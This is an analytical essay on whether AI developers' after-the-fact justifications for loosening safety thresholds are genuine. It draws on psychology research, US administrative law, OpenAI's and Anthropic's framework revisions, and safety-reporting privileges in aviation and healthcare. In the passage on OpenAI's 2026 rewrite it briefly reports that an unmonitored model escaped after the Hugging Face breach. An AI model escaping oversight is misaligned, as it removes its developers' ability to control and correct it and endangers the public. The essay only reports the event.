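A legal requirement can easily make developers write something, but candor won't be their best option unless the regulator can recognize and penalize a bland memo. *Catastrophic Liability* gives a worrying example. Before the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan's nuclear industry had formal compliance procedures, yet people in it practiced what two researchers called "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Kierans and colleagues conclude that documentation rules must demand real engagement with risks, which is right but hard to write into law.

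Requiring disclosure can still improve a record that nobody would have volunteered. Members of the Federal Reserve's committee had no choice about being taped, and once outsiders could read the transcripts, they prepared better but asked fewer questions. A developer required to report might likewise do better analysis, even if its staff debated that analysis less well. That would still be an improvement for a safety team that had planned to do no analysis.

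The wording of the requirement also matters. A lawyer can answer a request for "a justification" with one smooth sentence. It is harder to answer the European code's request for the conditions under which the justification would fail, because a useful answer has to name something that could happen. If the company says that no such conditions exist, an official can see at once that the answer is poor. But none of these answers show whether the executives acted on the reasons given.

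Several states are turning to outside auditors, who could compare the published documents with the company's own records. CSIS reports that Illinois requires independent evaluation. According to Moses, California has chosen a voluntary system in which an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability in a later lawsuit. In New York, supporters of a second RAISE Act want state-licensed auditors to conduct independent audits (StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026)). An auditor can notice when a justification contradicts the test results, but she can't check it against a discussion held by phone.

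Casper and colleagues also answer the complaint that compulsory documents will lead to more liability. They reply that people would decide on liability later, in light of the evidence, and that a democracy shouldn't be protected from information about the products it uses. That is a good answer to a company that wants to keep the public ignorant, but it doesn't help the engineer deciding how to word the document, who knows that it may be used against her employer and that a blander one would also meet the requirement.

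Kierans and colleagues suggest that a cap on liability could encourage AI developers to accept certified safety and documentation standards. Their model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the American nuclear industry has to pay after an accident. In the invented example, a $300 million cap would cut the expected cost of the candid memo to $2.4 million, well below that of the bland one. But the cap would also weaken the 7D effect. With the memo on file, the company would pay up to $1.68 million without a cap for a safeguard that halved the remaining risk, but only up to $1.2 million with one. Victims would also have to look elsewhere for compensation if their total losses exceeded $300 million.

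## Can reasons written afterwards be trusted?

Suppose the developer in the invented example writes no memo and relies on the 30 days California allows for publishing a justification. At a meeting, the executive raises the biological-weapons threshold because the test results look reassuring and a competitor plans to release on the 14th. The evaluator objects. Four weeks later, someone has to write down why the threshold changed.

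That person could still write an accurate record that includes the test results, the objection and the six-week delay. She could also write a selective one that includes only the test results. Every sentence would be true, but readers would think the evidence alone had settled the matter. Or she could write a pretext, a reason that didn't influence the executive's decision. For example, she might say the company wanted to align its threshold with new research on how attackers work, although nobody at the meeting had read that research.

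A true statement about the tests can be either a pretext or a selective record, depending on what the executive would have done if the tests had gone badly. If she would have kept the old threshold, the tests were a real reason, and a record that mentions only them is selective. If she would have raised the threshold anyway to keep up with the competitor, the tests were a pretext, however well the team ran them.

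The difference matters to the team that takes over the threshold next year. With a selective record, the team might repeat the tests without noticing that the competitor has since canceled its release. A pretext about new research would lead it to study papers that had nothing to do with the decision.

### Why the executive herself may not know

The executive may not be able to say what she would have done. In 2005, psychologists led by Petter Johansson and Lars Hall published an experiment in which people looked at pairs of photographs and chose the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but in some trials he used a card trick to hand them the rejected one instead. People noticed no more than about a quarter of these switches. When they missed a switch, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing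 to a feature that only the wrong face had, such as earrings.

An executive who has spent two weeks on a threshold will remember much more about her decision than someone who spent seconds on a trivial choice between faces, but her reasons are harder to separate. The test results and the competitor's date both favored raising the threshold, so she never had to find out which one she was relying on. By the time she explains the decision in writing, she has probably explained it to several colleagues and learned which reason they found most convincing. She may sincerely believe that this was her main reason whether or not it was, so her sincerity doesn't tell a reader much.

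### Expecting to explain, and explaining afterwards

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean expecting to have to justify one's judgments to others. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the experiments and found that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask and cares about how people reached their judgment. If people know what the audience thinks, they tend to shift toward it. If they have already committed themselves, they mostly look for arguments that they were right.

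In a typical experiment, which Philip Tetlock published in 1983, students read the evidence from a murder case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Some read the evidence against him first, and others read the evidence in his favor first. Students who didn't expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they had read first. Students who knew from the start that they would have to justify it largely avoided this mistake. Those who learned this only after reading the evidence did no better than students who never had to explain anything. By then, they had apparently interpreted the later evidence to fit their first impression.

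In 1989, Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger tested how committing to an opinion affects people's thinking about it. They asked students for their opinions on disputed political questions and for their thoughts about each one. Students who expected to explain themselves to someone whose views they didn't know, and who listed their thoughts before giving an opinion, considered more sides of the question. Those who expected to explain themselves but gave their opinion first listed more thoughts that defended it and fewer that conceded points to the other side.

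Writing can also make judgments more accurate. In *Effects of Rater Accountability*, Mero and Motowidlo (1995) had 247 undergraduates rate the performance of workers in a videotaped simulation. Those who had to justify their ratings in writing rated more accurately. But when the experimenters suggested that earlier ratings had been too low, students gave higher ones. A safety team might similarly lower its risk estimate if it knew the executive thought the last one was too high.

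Accountability doesn't always improve judgment, even when it comes early. Lerner and Tetlock (2003) concluded in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making* that only a few special kinds of accountability make people think harder, and that thinking harder sometimes makes their judgments worse. In one experiment, students who expected to justify their predictions of someone's grades paid more attention to irrelevant facts about that person. Hall (2015) lists other harmful effects researchers have linked to accountability, including wasted resources and more age stereotyping.

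This may not fully apply to a committee at an AI company. The students worked alone, for a short time, on questions that wouldn't affect their careers, and they answered to a stranger. Committee members often know what the person in charge wants, and can share the blame for a bad decision. *Do the Right Thing* tested professionals from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, and its results differed considerably from those in the laboratory. Accountability sometimes led managers to emphasize what the people they answered to would find acceptable instead of what was most accurate. The conformity among newcomers at the Federal Reserve is consistent with this.

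In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) describes a report that Anthropic wrote in 2025 to explain why its new safeguards met its own standard. He worked on the report and later led the rewriting of the company's safety framework. He recalls that when colleagues proposed changing the safeguards, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He thinks this discouraged changes that increased risk. This is one employee's impression, but it fits the recommendation drawn from the experiments, since the colleagues expected, before they decided, that they would have to explain themselves.

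A memo is most likely to improve a decision if the team writes it beforehand, for a reader whose answer they can't predict. If the reader is an executive who has already announced the launch date, the team would probably write a defense of the launch, even if they finished it a week earlier.

### Holding a government agency to its first reasons

When American courts review a federal agency's decision, they generally consider only the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision, so they don't have to work out whether an official remembers her reasons correctly.

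The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). While the Securities and Exchange Commission was reviewing a utility company's reorganization, the company's managers bought some of its stock. The Commission refused to let them exchange it on the same terms as other stockholders because it thought earlier court decisions forbade this, but the Supreme Court found that they didn't. The Commission's lawyers then defended the refusal by citing its experience with such reorganizations, but the Court wouldn't uphold the decision for a reason the Commission hadn't relied on. The Commission reconsidered the case and reached the same result, this time relying on its experience, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947. So an agency may change its reasons, but it has to make a new decision and take responsibility for it.

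In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to DACA, a program that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. In 2017, the department's acting head, Elaine Duke, ended the program in a short memo because the attorney general had advised that the program was illegal. A judge found her explanation inadequate and gave the department a chance to explain further. Nine months after Duke's memo, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote another that added several policy reasons.

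The Court refused, by five votes to four, to consider the new reasons. Nielsen could have made a new decision with reasons of her own, but she left Duke's decision in place. That meant she could only explain Duke's reasons more fully, and most of her memo gave different ones. The decision failed on its original reasons because Duke hadn't considered continuing to protect people from deportation while ending their work permits and other benefits, or how much people had come to rely on the program.

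According to the blog Notice & Comment, the government argued that a court had invited Nielsen's memo and that it gave the views of the responsible official. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented on this point, thought the rule should exclude only arguments that lawyers invent during a lawsuit. He saw little sense in ignoring a cabinet secretary's explanation and then sending the case back so the same department could explain itself. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that accepting later reasons would force courts and litigants to "chase a moving target". Eidelson (2020), who had co-written a brief for some of the challengers, agrees with Roberts in *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents*.

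Kavanaugh is right that following the rule takes time and may lead to the same result. But a new decision has a new date and an official who answers for it, so the public can tell which reasons came first, which is hard to do with a supplementary memo.

A court can reject a decision even when its reasons were given on time, if those reasons were invented. In March 2018, Wilbur Ross, the secretary of commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court accepted that he could lawfully add such a question and had enough evidence to support doing so. But internal records showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for an agency to request it. Chief Justice Roberts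 concluded that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived", and the Court sent the decision back to the Commerce Department. As Lawfare points out, Roberts again found the administration's stated reason unconvincing a year later, in the DACA case.

The Court also said that an official may have reasons beyond the ones he states. By that standard, a developer that wanted to keep up with a competitor could still honestly cite reassuring tests as a reason for its decision, provided the tests had really mattered. The census case shows how much outsiders depend on internal records. Ross's announcement looked reasonable by itself, and the challengers could prove the pretext only because they had obtained his department's emails and questioned its officials.

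### Why a developer may change its reasons

The *Chenery* rule binds federal agencies because they use power that Congress gave them, and courts must check that they use it lawfully. A private company generally needs no official reason for a business decision. If the attack victims' families sue for negligence, the jury decides whether raising the threshold was reasonable. The company's expert can defend that decision with an argument that nobody at the company had thought of.

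American employment law is stricter. An employer accused of firing someone because of her race or age can't defend itself by citing misconduct it discovered only after firing her, because that couldn't have been its reason. The discovery may still reduce what the employer has to pay. If the employer's explanation keeps changing, the jury may treat this as evidence that the employer is hiding its real reason. A developer faces no equivalent rule when it changes a threshold, and SB 53 doesn't say that the justification a developer publishes must be its real reason.

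A company is more exposed than an agency in one respect. The families' lawyer can question the executive under oath about the thinking behind the decision, but courts rarely let anyone question agency officials that way unless there are strong signs of bad faith.

A developer could voluntarily adopt the *Chenery* rule by finalizing its written reasons before a change took effect and having a reviewer judge the change on those reasons alone. If the reasons were inadequate, the developer could explain them more fully or make a new decision with newly dated reasons. The reviewer would need the power to suspend the change in the meantime, as a court can. Otherwise the developer could leave the change in force while it looked for a better argument.

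This would have drawbacks. An agency that can't add reasons later has an incentive to list every possible reason at the start. A developer might do the same, and list the competitor's date ninth out of twelve. A fixed statement of reasons would also give an opponent a convenient exhibit. The rule prevents a company from replacing its reasons, but it doesn't ensure that the first set is honest, as the census case shows.

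### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, tracked four kinds of risk in its first version, from December 2023. One was persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework on April 15, 2025.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would now track a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met these criteria. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigns. It also reduced its capability levels to two, and automated more of its tests because it was now improving its models more often. A new clause let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released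 a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly and to check first that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI revised the framework right before releasing a new model, o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the revision also followed reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews. A reader could infer that OpenAI had changed the rules to release models faster.

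Others criticized the content of the update. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, had some praise for it but objected that the company no longer promised to test models after further training that might bring out dangerous abilities (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a comparison of the two versions, describes the new structure as more sensible but the document as not much of a commitment.

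An outsider can confirm some of this by comparing the two versions. OpenAI didn't mention the change Adler noticed in its announcement, so its account of what changed is at least selective. The dates are also public, and o3 came out the day after the announcement. But the timing is limited evidence about persuasion, because OpenAI had rated its recent models "medium" for persuasion and the old framework allowed releases at that level. Persuasion doesn't seem to have been holding up a launch, though a "high" rating for a later model could have.

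An outsider can't establish whether the five criteria came first. OpenAI may have chosen them on general grounds and then found that persuasion didn't meet them, or it may have decided to drop persuasion and then looked for criteria that would exclude it. The published text would be the same either way. A dated draft of the criteria from before anyone had applied them to persuasion would largely settle the question.

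In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's new safety measures to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its Astra model might meet the framework's "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. These reasons are easier to check because the attack was already public and the company gave them before it had new wording to defend. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki also admitted that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do, an explanation that a company has little reason to invent.

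Outsiders still can't establish some basic facts about who applies the Preparedness Framework. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but the company says that the team remains (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI could also argue that California's SB 53 doesn't require it to publish a justification when it rewrites the Preparedness Framework, because its *Frontier Governance Framework* names itself, rather than the Preparedness Framework, as the company's framework under that law.

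### Anthropic's rewrite of 2026

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally set safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. If a model reached a level before its safeguards were ready, the company was supposed to stop training or releasing such models until they were. Version 3.0, from February 24, 2026, dropped this pledge. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. It lists stronger measures separately, as recommendations for the whole industry.

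In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company alone might be unable to achieve some safeguards for more capable models, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable state hackers. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, put more weight on competitors. He told *TIME* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

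Karnofsky gives yet another account. He says he had been pushing for the change since February 2025, mainly because he thought the old policy had design flaws, and he specifically denies that a recent realization about regulation prompted it. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause on its own, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but people under that kind of pressure are badly placed to judge whether they gave in to it.

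These accounts may be compatible, because people can support the same decision for different reasons. Karnofsky says in a footnote that both his account and the company's are honest. But Karnofsky, the lead drafter, did not make the final decision. The chief executive and the board approved the policy unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of the *TIME* article. None of the public accounts shows which reason persuaded them.

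Some critics thought the explanation was simpler, as in Semafor's headline, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One commenter on Karnofsky's post called the rewrite a broken promise. He said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had dismissed his warnings that the company could never defend itself against state hackers. If he remembers correctly, one of the reasons Anthropic gave in 2026 had been available for years. Karnofsky partly confirms this, writing that he had doubted from the beginning that such defenses were achievable if AI advanced quickly.

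The harder question is why Anthropic changed the policy when it did. Karnofsky says the company's leaders thought their models might well cross the higher thresholds within two years, an answer both sides could accept. The old pledge could then soon have required a pause. A critic would see avoiding that as the motive, but Karnofsky saw a reason to fix a bad rule before it did damage, because he thinks a pause by one company would have achieved little. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* cautiously supports him. It says honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but it raises concerns that other companies will use the change as an excuse and that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

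Later conduct provides a little evidence about earlier reasons. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic said it would delay its newest model by six weeks to develop better protections, and might wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January (CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026)). That counts against the view that it dropped the pledge because it would never slow down, but it doesn't show what the board was thinking in February. The papers sent to the board would be better evidence, especially if they showed whether anyone had argued for keeping the pledge.

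Anthropic does make its changes fairly easy to trace. It keeps a dated log of every version, with marked-up comparisons for most of them, though not for 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of old goals, including how confident the company was of reaching them. But the reasons in the log are often very short. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, much like the developer in the invented example, and the only reason in the log is "to better track the threat model of concern". A year earlier, it had narrowed a security standard by excluding more kinds of insiders. The log lists this as a minor revision, with no mention that the company began applying the standard to a new model eight days later.

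### Signs that a reason came afterwards

Courts and regulators usually do not tell outsiders whether a company's reasons are genuine. Outsiders can see some signs in the documents that they are not, but each sign can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| No rejected options | The document is a short public summary | The alternatives that the decision-makers saw, and why they turned them down |
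| No dissent | Everyone agreed | Whether anyone could object in writing, and how often people have |
| Reasons that postdate the decision | Someone wrote down old reasons late | A draft, test result or message from before the decision |
| Explanations that shift | Different people had different reasons | Which reason the people with the final say relied on |

Anthropic's announcement names a rejected option. The company could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. OpenAI's 2025 announcement doesn't mention any rejected options, but this is only weak evidence against OpenAI, because companies rarely discuss alternatives in announcements. The same omission would be much more suspicious in an internal memo.

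A lack of recorded dissent means more when it recurs across decisions. Suppose someone in a healthy safety team objects to about 30 percent of threshold decisions. A single decision without a recorded objection is then normal, but the chance of nine in a row is only about 4 percent (0.7 to the ninth power), assuming the decisions are independent. After such a run, either the team is unusually harmonious or people have stopped writing down their objections. A company that knows outsiders look for dissent could add a mild objection for show, so it also helps to check whether any objection ever changed a decision.

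Dates are harder to fake. If the justification for the new threshold cites a study that came out two weeks after the executive raised it, the study can't have been her reason, though it may still be a good reason to keep the threshold. It is harder to spot when a company notices a benefit after the fact and then offers it as the explanation. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late and said the delay had allowed its teams to do better tests. That may well be true, but it doesn't show whether the company delayed for that purpose or was just late.

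The *Regents* distinction is useful when an explanation changes, because it separates adding detail to the old reason from replacing it. Suppose the developer first says it raised its threshold because tests showed that its model gave novices little help. If it later publishes the tests, it is adding detail to that reason. If someone finds a flaw in the tests and the developer then says the old threshold was always too strict, it is giving a new reason. OpenAI did something similar when it said it had deleted the pirated books because it wasn't using them and later withdrew that explanation. The new reason may be sound, but the developer raised its threshold because of tests it no longer defends, so it should decide again whether to keep the higher threshold.

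## Have other fields made candid safety records safe to write?

A developer would have less reason to write a more flattering account of a safety decision afterwards if nobody could use the candid record against it. Lawmakers have tried to provide this kind of protection for pilots, hospitals, factories and banks, and aviation is the usual model. Some of their rules create a new legal privilege for safety records. Others give limited-use protection, which lets people use a safety record for some purposes, such as learning from it, but not for others, such as proving liability.

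### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

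In April 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting program that waived most penalties for people who reported promptly. After six months it had received no reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. Pilots didn't want to confess to the agency that could ground them. The FAA then asked NASA, which does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

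*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) cites testimony that reporting then rose about tenfold. The testimony came from the new system's supporters, and the figure can't be right if the FAA had received no reports. But in both accounts, reporting rose sharply when the recipient changed. The FAA had already been offering to waive penalties, so the waiver alone can't explain the increase.

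A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude can describe the mistake on a NASA form. NASA first screens the forms for crimes and accidents, and passes any that describe them to the authorities with the names attached. An analyst with aviation experience reads the rest and may phone the pilot to ask why the mistake happened. The analyst then deletes every detail that could identify anyone. NASA date-stamps the strip of the form that carries the pilot's name, returns it to the pilot, and keeps no copy. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that nobody has breached this confidentiality since NASA began running the system.

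The FAA can't use the pilot's report, or anything derived from it, to punish her. If it learns of the mistake another way, such as from a controller, it can still record a violation, but it won't fine her or suspend her license if she qualifies for protection. To qualify, the mistake must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. She must also have had no violation on record for five years and have sent NASA her report within 10 days.

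The waiver originally protected everyone involved in an incident as soon as anybody reported it. In 1979, the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish it. He said it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in two years, and that one airline gave its pilots blank forms to file whenever they might have broken a rule. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing," he said, "and freedom from accountability is quite another." His opponents replied that more than a quarter of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA hadn't checked with NASA in time. The two sides compromised on a waiver that protects only the person who files.

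The compromise may have saved the system, since Reynard thinks in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the broader waiver would eventually have ended the program. He ran it for NASA, so he had no incentive to play down what reporters needed. He thinks a reporting system might manage without waiving penalties, but not without a promise that nobody will use the report itself against the person who wrote it.

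Reports kept increasing after 1979. They rose from about 3,000 a year at the start to 32,000 by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), and NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. But the number of reports is a poor measure of candor. Each person must now file her own report to be protected, so two pilots and a controller may file three reports about one event. Airlines can also forward copies of reports from their own systems. Nobody knows how many incidents go unreported, and analysts don't investigate most reports, so the FAA advises against using the reports to measure trends.

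The content of the reports is better evidence. Reynard says that people admitted human error in more than 70 percent of about 297,000 reports, and a frightened pilot would leave out such an admission. Some reports clearly helped. In the late 1970s, a pilot wrote that controllers at Las Vegas had cleared him down to 3,500 feet near mountains where the safe minimum was 4,800. It was the second such report, and after NASA passed on the warning, the FAA changed its procedures.

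The closest thing to an experiment is an older FAA program for reporting near collisions, which began in 1968. The FAA withdrew immunity after about a year, reports fell steeply, and by 1971 the agency had abandoned the program. Eisenbraun took this history from people who were arguing for immunity at the time, but Bond, who was arguing against immunity, doesn't seem to have disputed their account.

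### Airline programs and the Comair crash

Many airlines also have an Aviation Safety Action Program, in which employees report to a committee of an airline manager, an FAA inspector and usually a union representative. If the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee, though the committee may send her for retraining. FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) excludes reckless or intentional violations, along with reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsehood. It also calls for the program's manager to record any fix the committee recommended but the airline declined, along with the airline's reason. A similar rule could help an AI safety team that never answered an evaluator's dissent.

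A committee can be too lenient. In January 2006, a mechanic died in El Paso while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. Within a day, the pilots asked for protection, and the committee accepted the accident into the program. The FAA's inspector on the committee had once flown for the pilots' airline, and he later gave the airline confidential information about a complaint over the decision. In *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009), the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General objected that investigators examine every accident anyway, so the pilots' report was unlikely to add anything. The office also found that some committees treated the program as an amnesty. NASA says it guards against divided loyalties by barring its analysts from also working for the FAA or an airline.

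The airline programs protect employees from the FAA but not the airline from lawsuits. In August 2006, a Comair jet crashed on takeoff in Lexington, Kentucky, killing 49 people. Comair tried to withhold its employees' safety reports from the plaintiffs, warning that without a privilege the program would "wither and die". The court ordered disclosure in 2008, and the judge told Comair to take its warning to the FAA or Congress. Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008) explains that Congress had only stopped the FAA from releasing such reports to the general public, which doesn't include plaintiffs bound by a confidentiality order. California's AI law similarly protects developers' risk summaries from public-records requests but not from discovery.

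In 1997, another court had granted American Airlines a new but limited privilege for the same kind of report, in *In re Air Crash near Cali, Colombia On Dec. 20, 1995*. The Kentucky court declined to follow that decision, partly because the FAA had since issued a regulation that expressly allowed disclosure by court order.

Comair's prediction was wrong, at least about participation. By January 2009, 73 airlines had programs. ASIAS, which pools safety data from airlines and government, grew from 7 members in 2007 to 42 in 2012 and more than 275 in 2025. These figures don't measure whether employees' reports stayed as frank. But pilots at American Airlines, US Airways and Comair itself pulled out of their programs around 2009, and the inspector general attributes this to disputes over how the airlines treated pilots who had reported. A pilot can lose her job over a report, while her airline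 pays the damages, so the people who write the records may care much less about discovery than their employers' lawyers do.

### Accident reports that juries don't see

After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board publishes two kinds of report. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 835.2 Definitions* explains that a factual report contains what the investigators found, and that lawyers may use it in court. The Board's own report adds conclusions, including the probable cause, and a federal statute bars its use in suits for damages. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which the judge excluded both the Board's report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

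Airlines and manufacturers can read the Board's conclusions and act on them, while the victims' families have to prove the cause with their own experts. This is a clear example of limited-use protection, but it covers what an investigator writes after a crash, not what the company wrote before it. A rule for American railroads is closer to a developer's situation. Railroads must file accident reports with the government, and the U.S. Code's *Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages* bars anyone from using those reports in a suit for damages over the matter reported. There seems to be no good study of whether this makes the railroads more candid.

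### Hospitals and the line between facts and analysis

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act gave American hospitals a stronger protection in 2005. In 1999, the Institute of Medicine had estimated that medical errors killed at least 44,000 hospital patients a year, and had argued that fear of lawsuits discouraged staff from reporting errors. The Act lets a hospital send its safety reports and analysis to a patient safety organization, a group of outside experts that compares reports from many hospitals. The U.S. Code section *Privilege and confidentiality protections* shields this material, known as patient safety work product, from subpoenas and discovery in federal, state and local cases, with a few exceptions.

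The act leaves ordinary records unprotected. Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose. The family's lawyer can get the patient's chart and any other record the hospital keeps outside its patient safety system. Sending a copy of the chart to the patient safety organization doesn't make the chart privileged. But if the hospital's safety staff discuss within that system why nobody caught the error, their discussion is privileged. The Federal Register's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008) adds that a hospital still has to meet its other reporting duties, using records the act doesn't protect.

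Hospitals and patients have mostly fought over documents that serve two purposes, such as an incident report that a state requires and that the hospital also sends to its patient safety organization. Kentucky's Supreme Court decided in 2014 that a hospital couldn't use the act to withhold information that state rules required it to record. In 2017, Florida's Supreme Court held that the act didn't override patients' state constitutional right to see records of medical mistakes.

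A federal appeals court was more protective of hospitals in 2024. Tara Loux, a doctor, had sued her former employers for discrimination and wanted their quality files. The trial judge ordered disclosure because the employers hadn't shown that they kept the files for the "sole purpose" of reporting to a patient safety organization. The appeals court found no such requirement in the act in *In re Baycare Medical Group Inc*. The difference would matter to an AI developer with a similar privilege, because its safety framework or a state law may require a written reason for a new threshold, and a court that reasoned like Kentucky's could order the developer to disclose it.

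HHS Office of Inspector General's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019) found that more than half of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and nearly all of those thought it valuable. The national database that Congress wanted has done less well. According to the office, 31 of the 74 organizations couldn't contribute to it in 2019 because they didn't use the standard reporting formats. The proportion of hospital patients harmed by their care has hardly changed. Among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, it was 27 percent in 2008 and 25 percent in 2018, according to the office's *The PSO Program*.

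The share of harm that staff report is a better test of candor than the amount of harm, because patients can still be harmed when staff are completely frank. In 2008, hospitals' incident systems missed about 86 percent of the harm that federal reviewers found. Ten years later they missed about half, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. This large improvement came in the first ten years in which hospitals could use the privilege, but hospitals also replaced paper records with electronic ones in those years. Much of the remaining underreporting seems to have little to do with legal risk. TechTarget reports that hospitals define harm so differently that staff in one may report an event that staff in another wouldn't count, and a privilege won't lead staff to report events they don't consider harm.

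### England's safe space

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which has had statutory powers since October 2023, investigates dangers in English health care without assigning blame. It can require people to answer questions, but its staff generally may not show interviews or notes to an employer, a regulator or the patient's family. The government calls this protection a "safe space". Staff can disclose material in a few cases, such as when there is a serious and continuing danger to patients, and the High Court can order disclosure if the interests of justice outweigh the likely harm to future investigations. The final report is public, but lawyers generally can't use it to prove liability.

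Some bereaved families and the charity Action against Medical Accidents objected to the safe space while Parliament was considering it. English hospitals have had a legal duty since 2014 to tell patients about serious mistakes in their care, and the charity thought a safe space would undermine that duty. A nurse might tell an investigator that a doctor had ignored an alarm before a child died, and the child's parents might never hear about it. Supporters answered that families can still get the hospital's own records and that the duty to tell them still applies. Both points are true, but they don't help the parents much if nobody at the hospital recorded that the doctor ignored the alarm, and a hospital that has already misled them is unlikely to volunteer it.

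It is too early to say whether staff speak more freely, and the body carries out too few investigations to measure this easily. Its independence is also in doubt. In 2025, a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash, a doctor and health-service leader, recommended moving the body into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. Even if the law stayed the same, a nurse might wonder who would read her interview, much as American pilots did in 1975.

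### When companies asked judges for a privilege

In the 1970 case *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital*, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., refused to give a dead patient's estate the minutes of meetings at which the hospital's doctors had reviewed his care. Congress hadn't created such a protection, but the judge thought that doctors wouldn't criticize one another's work if their remarks could be disclosed in a malpractice suit. Other organizations soon claimed the same "self-critical analysis" privilege for their safety reviews, hiring reviews and internal investigations.

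Most federal courts have since rejected it. The Supreme Court considered a similar claim in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), when a university wanted to withhold confidential assessments of tenure candidates. The Court noted that Congress could have protected such papers and hadn't. It also doubted that disclosure would do much damage, because while some reviewers might become less candid, others might support their opinions with specific examples, which would improve the assessments.

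*Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992) involved records closer to the invented threshold memo. An injured seaman wanted the minutes of safety meetings that the cruise company had held before his accident. The Ninth Circuit ordered the company to produce them. It reasoned that companies hold routine safety reviews anyway, not least to avoid being sued over accidents, so they don't need a privilege to encourage them. The court left open whether a review held after an accident might deserve more protection. A threshold memo is a routine review written before any accident, so a developer claiming this privilege for it would very probably lose.

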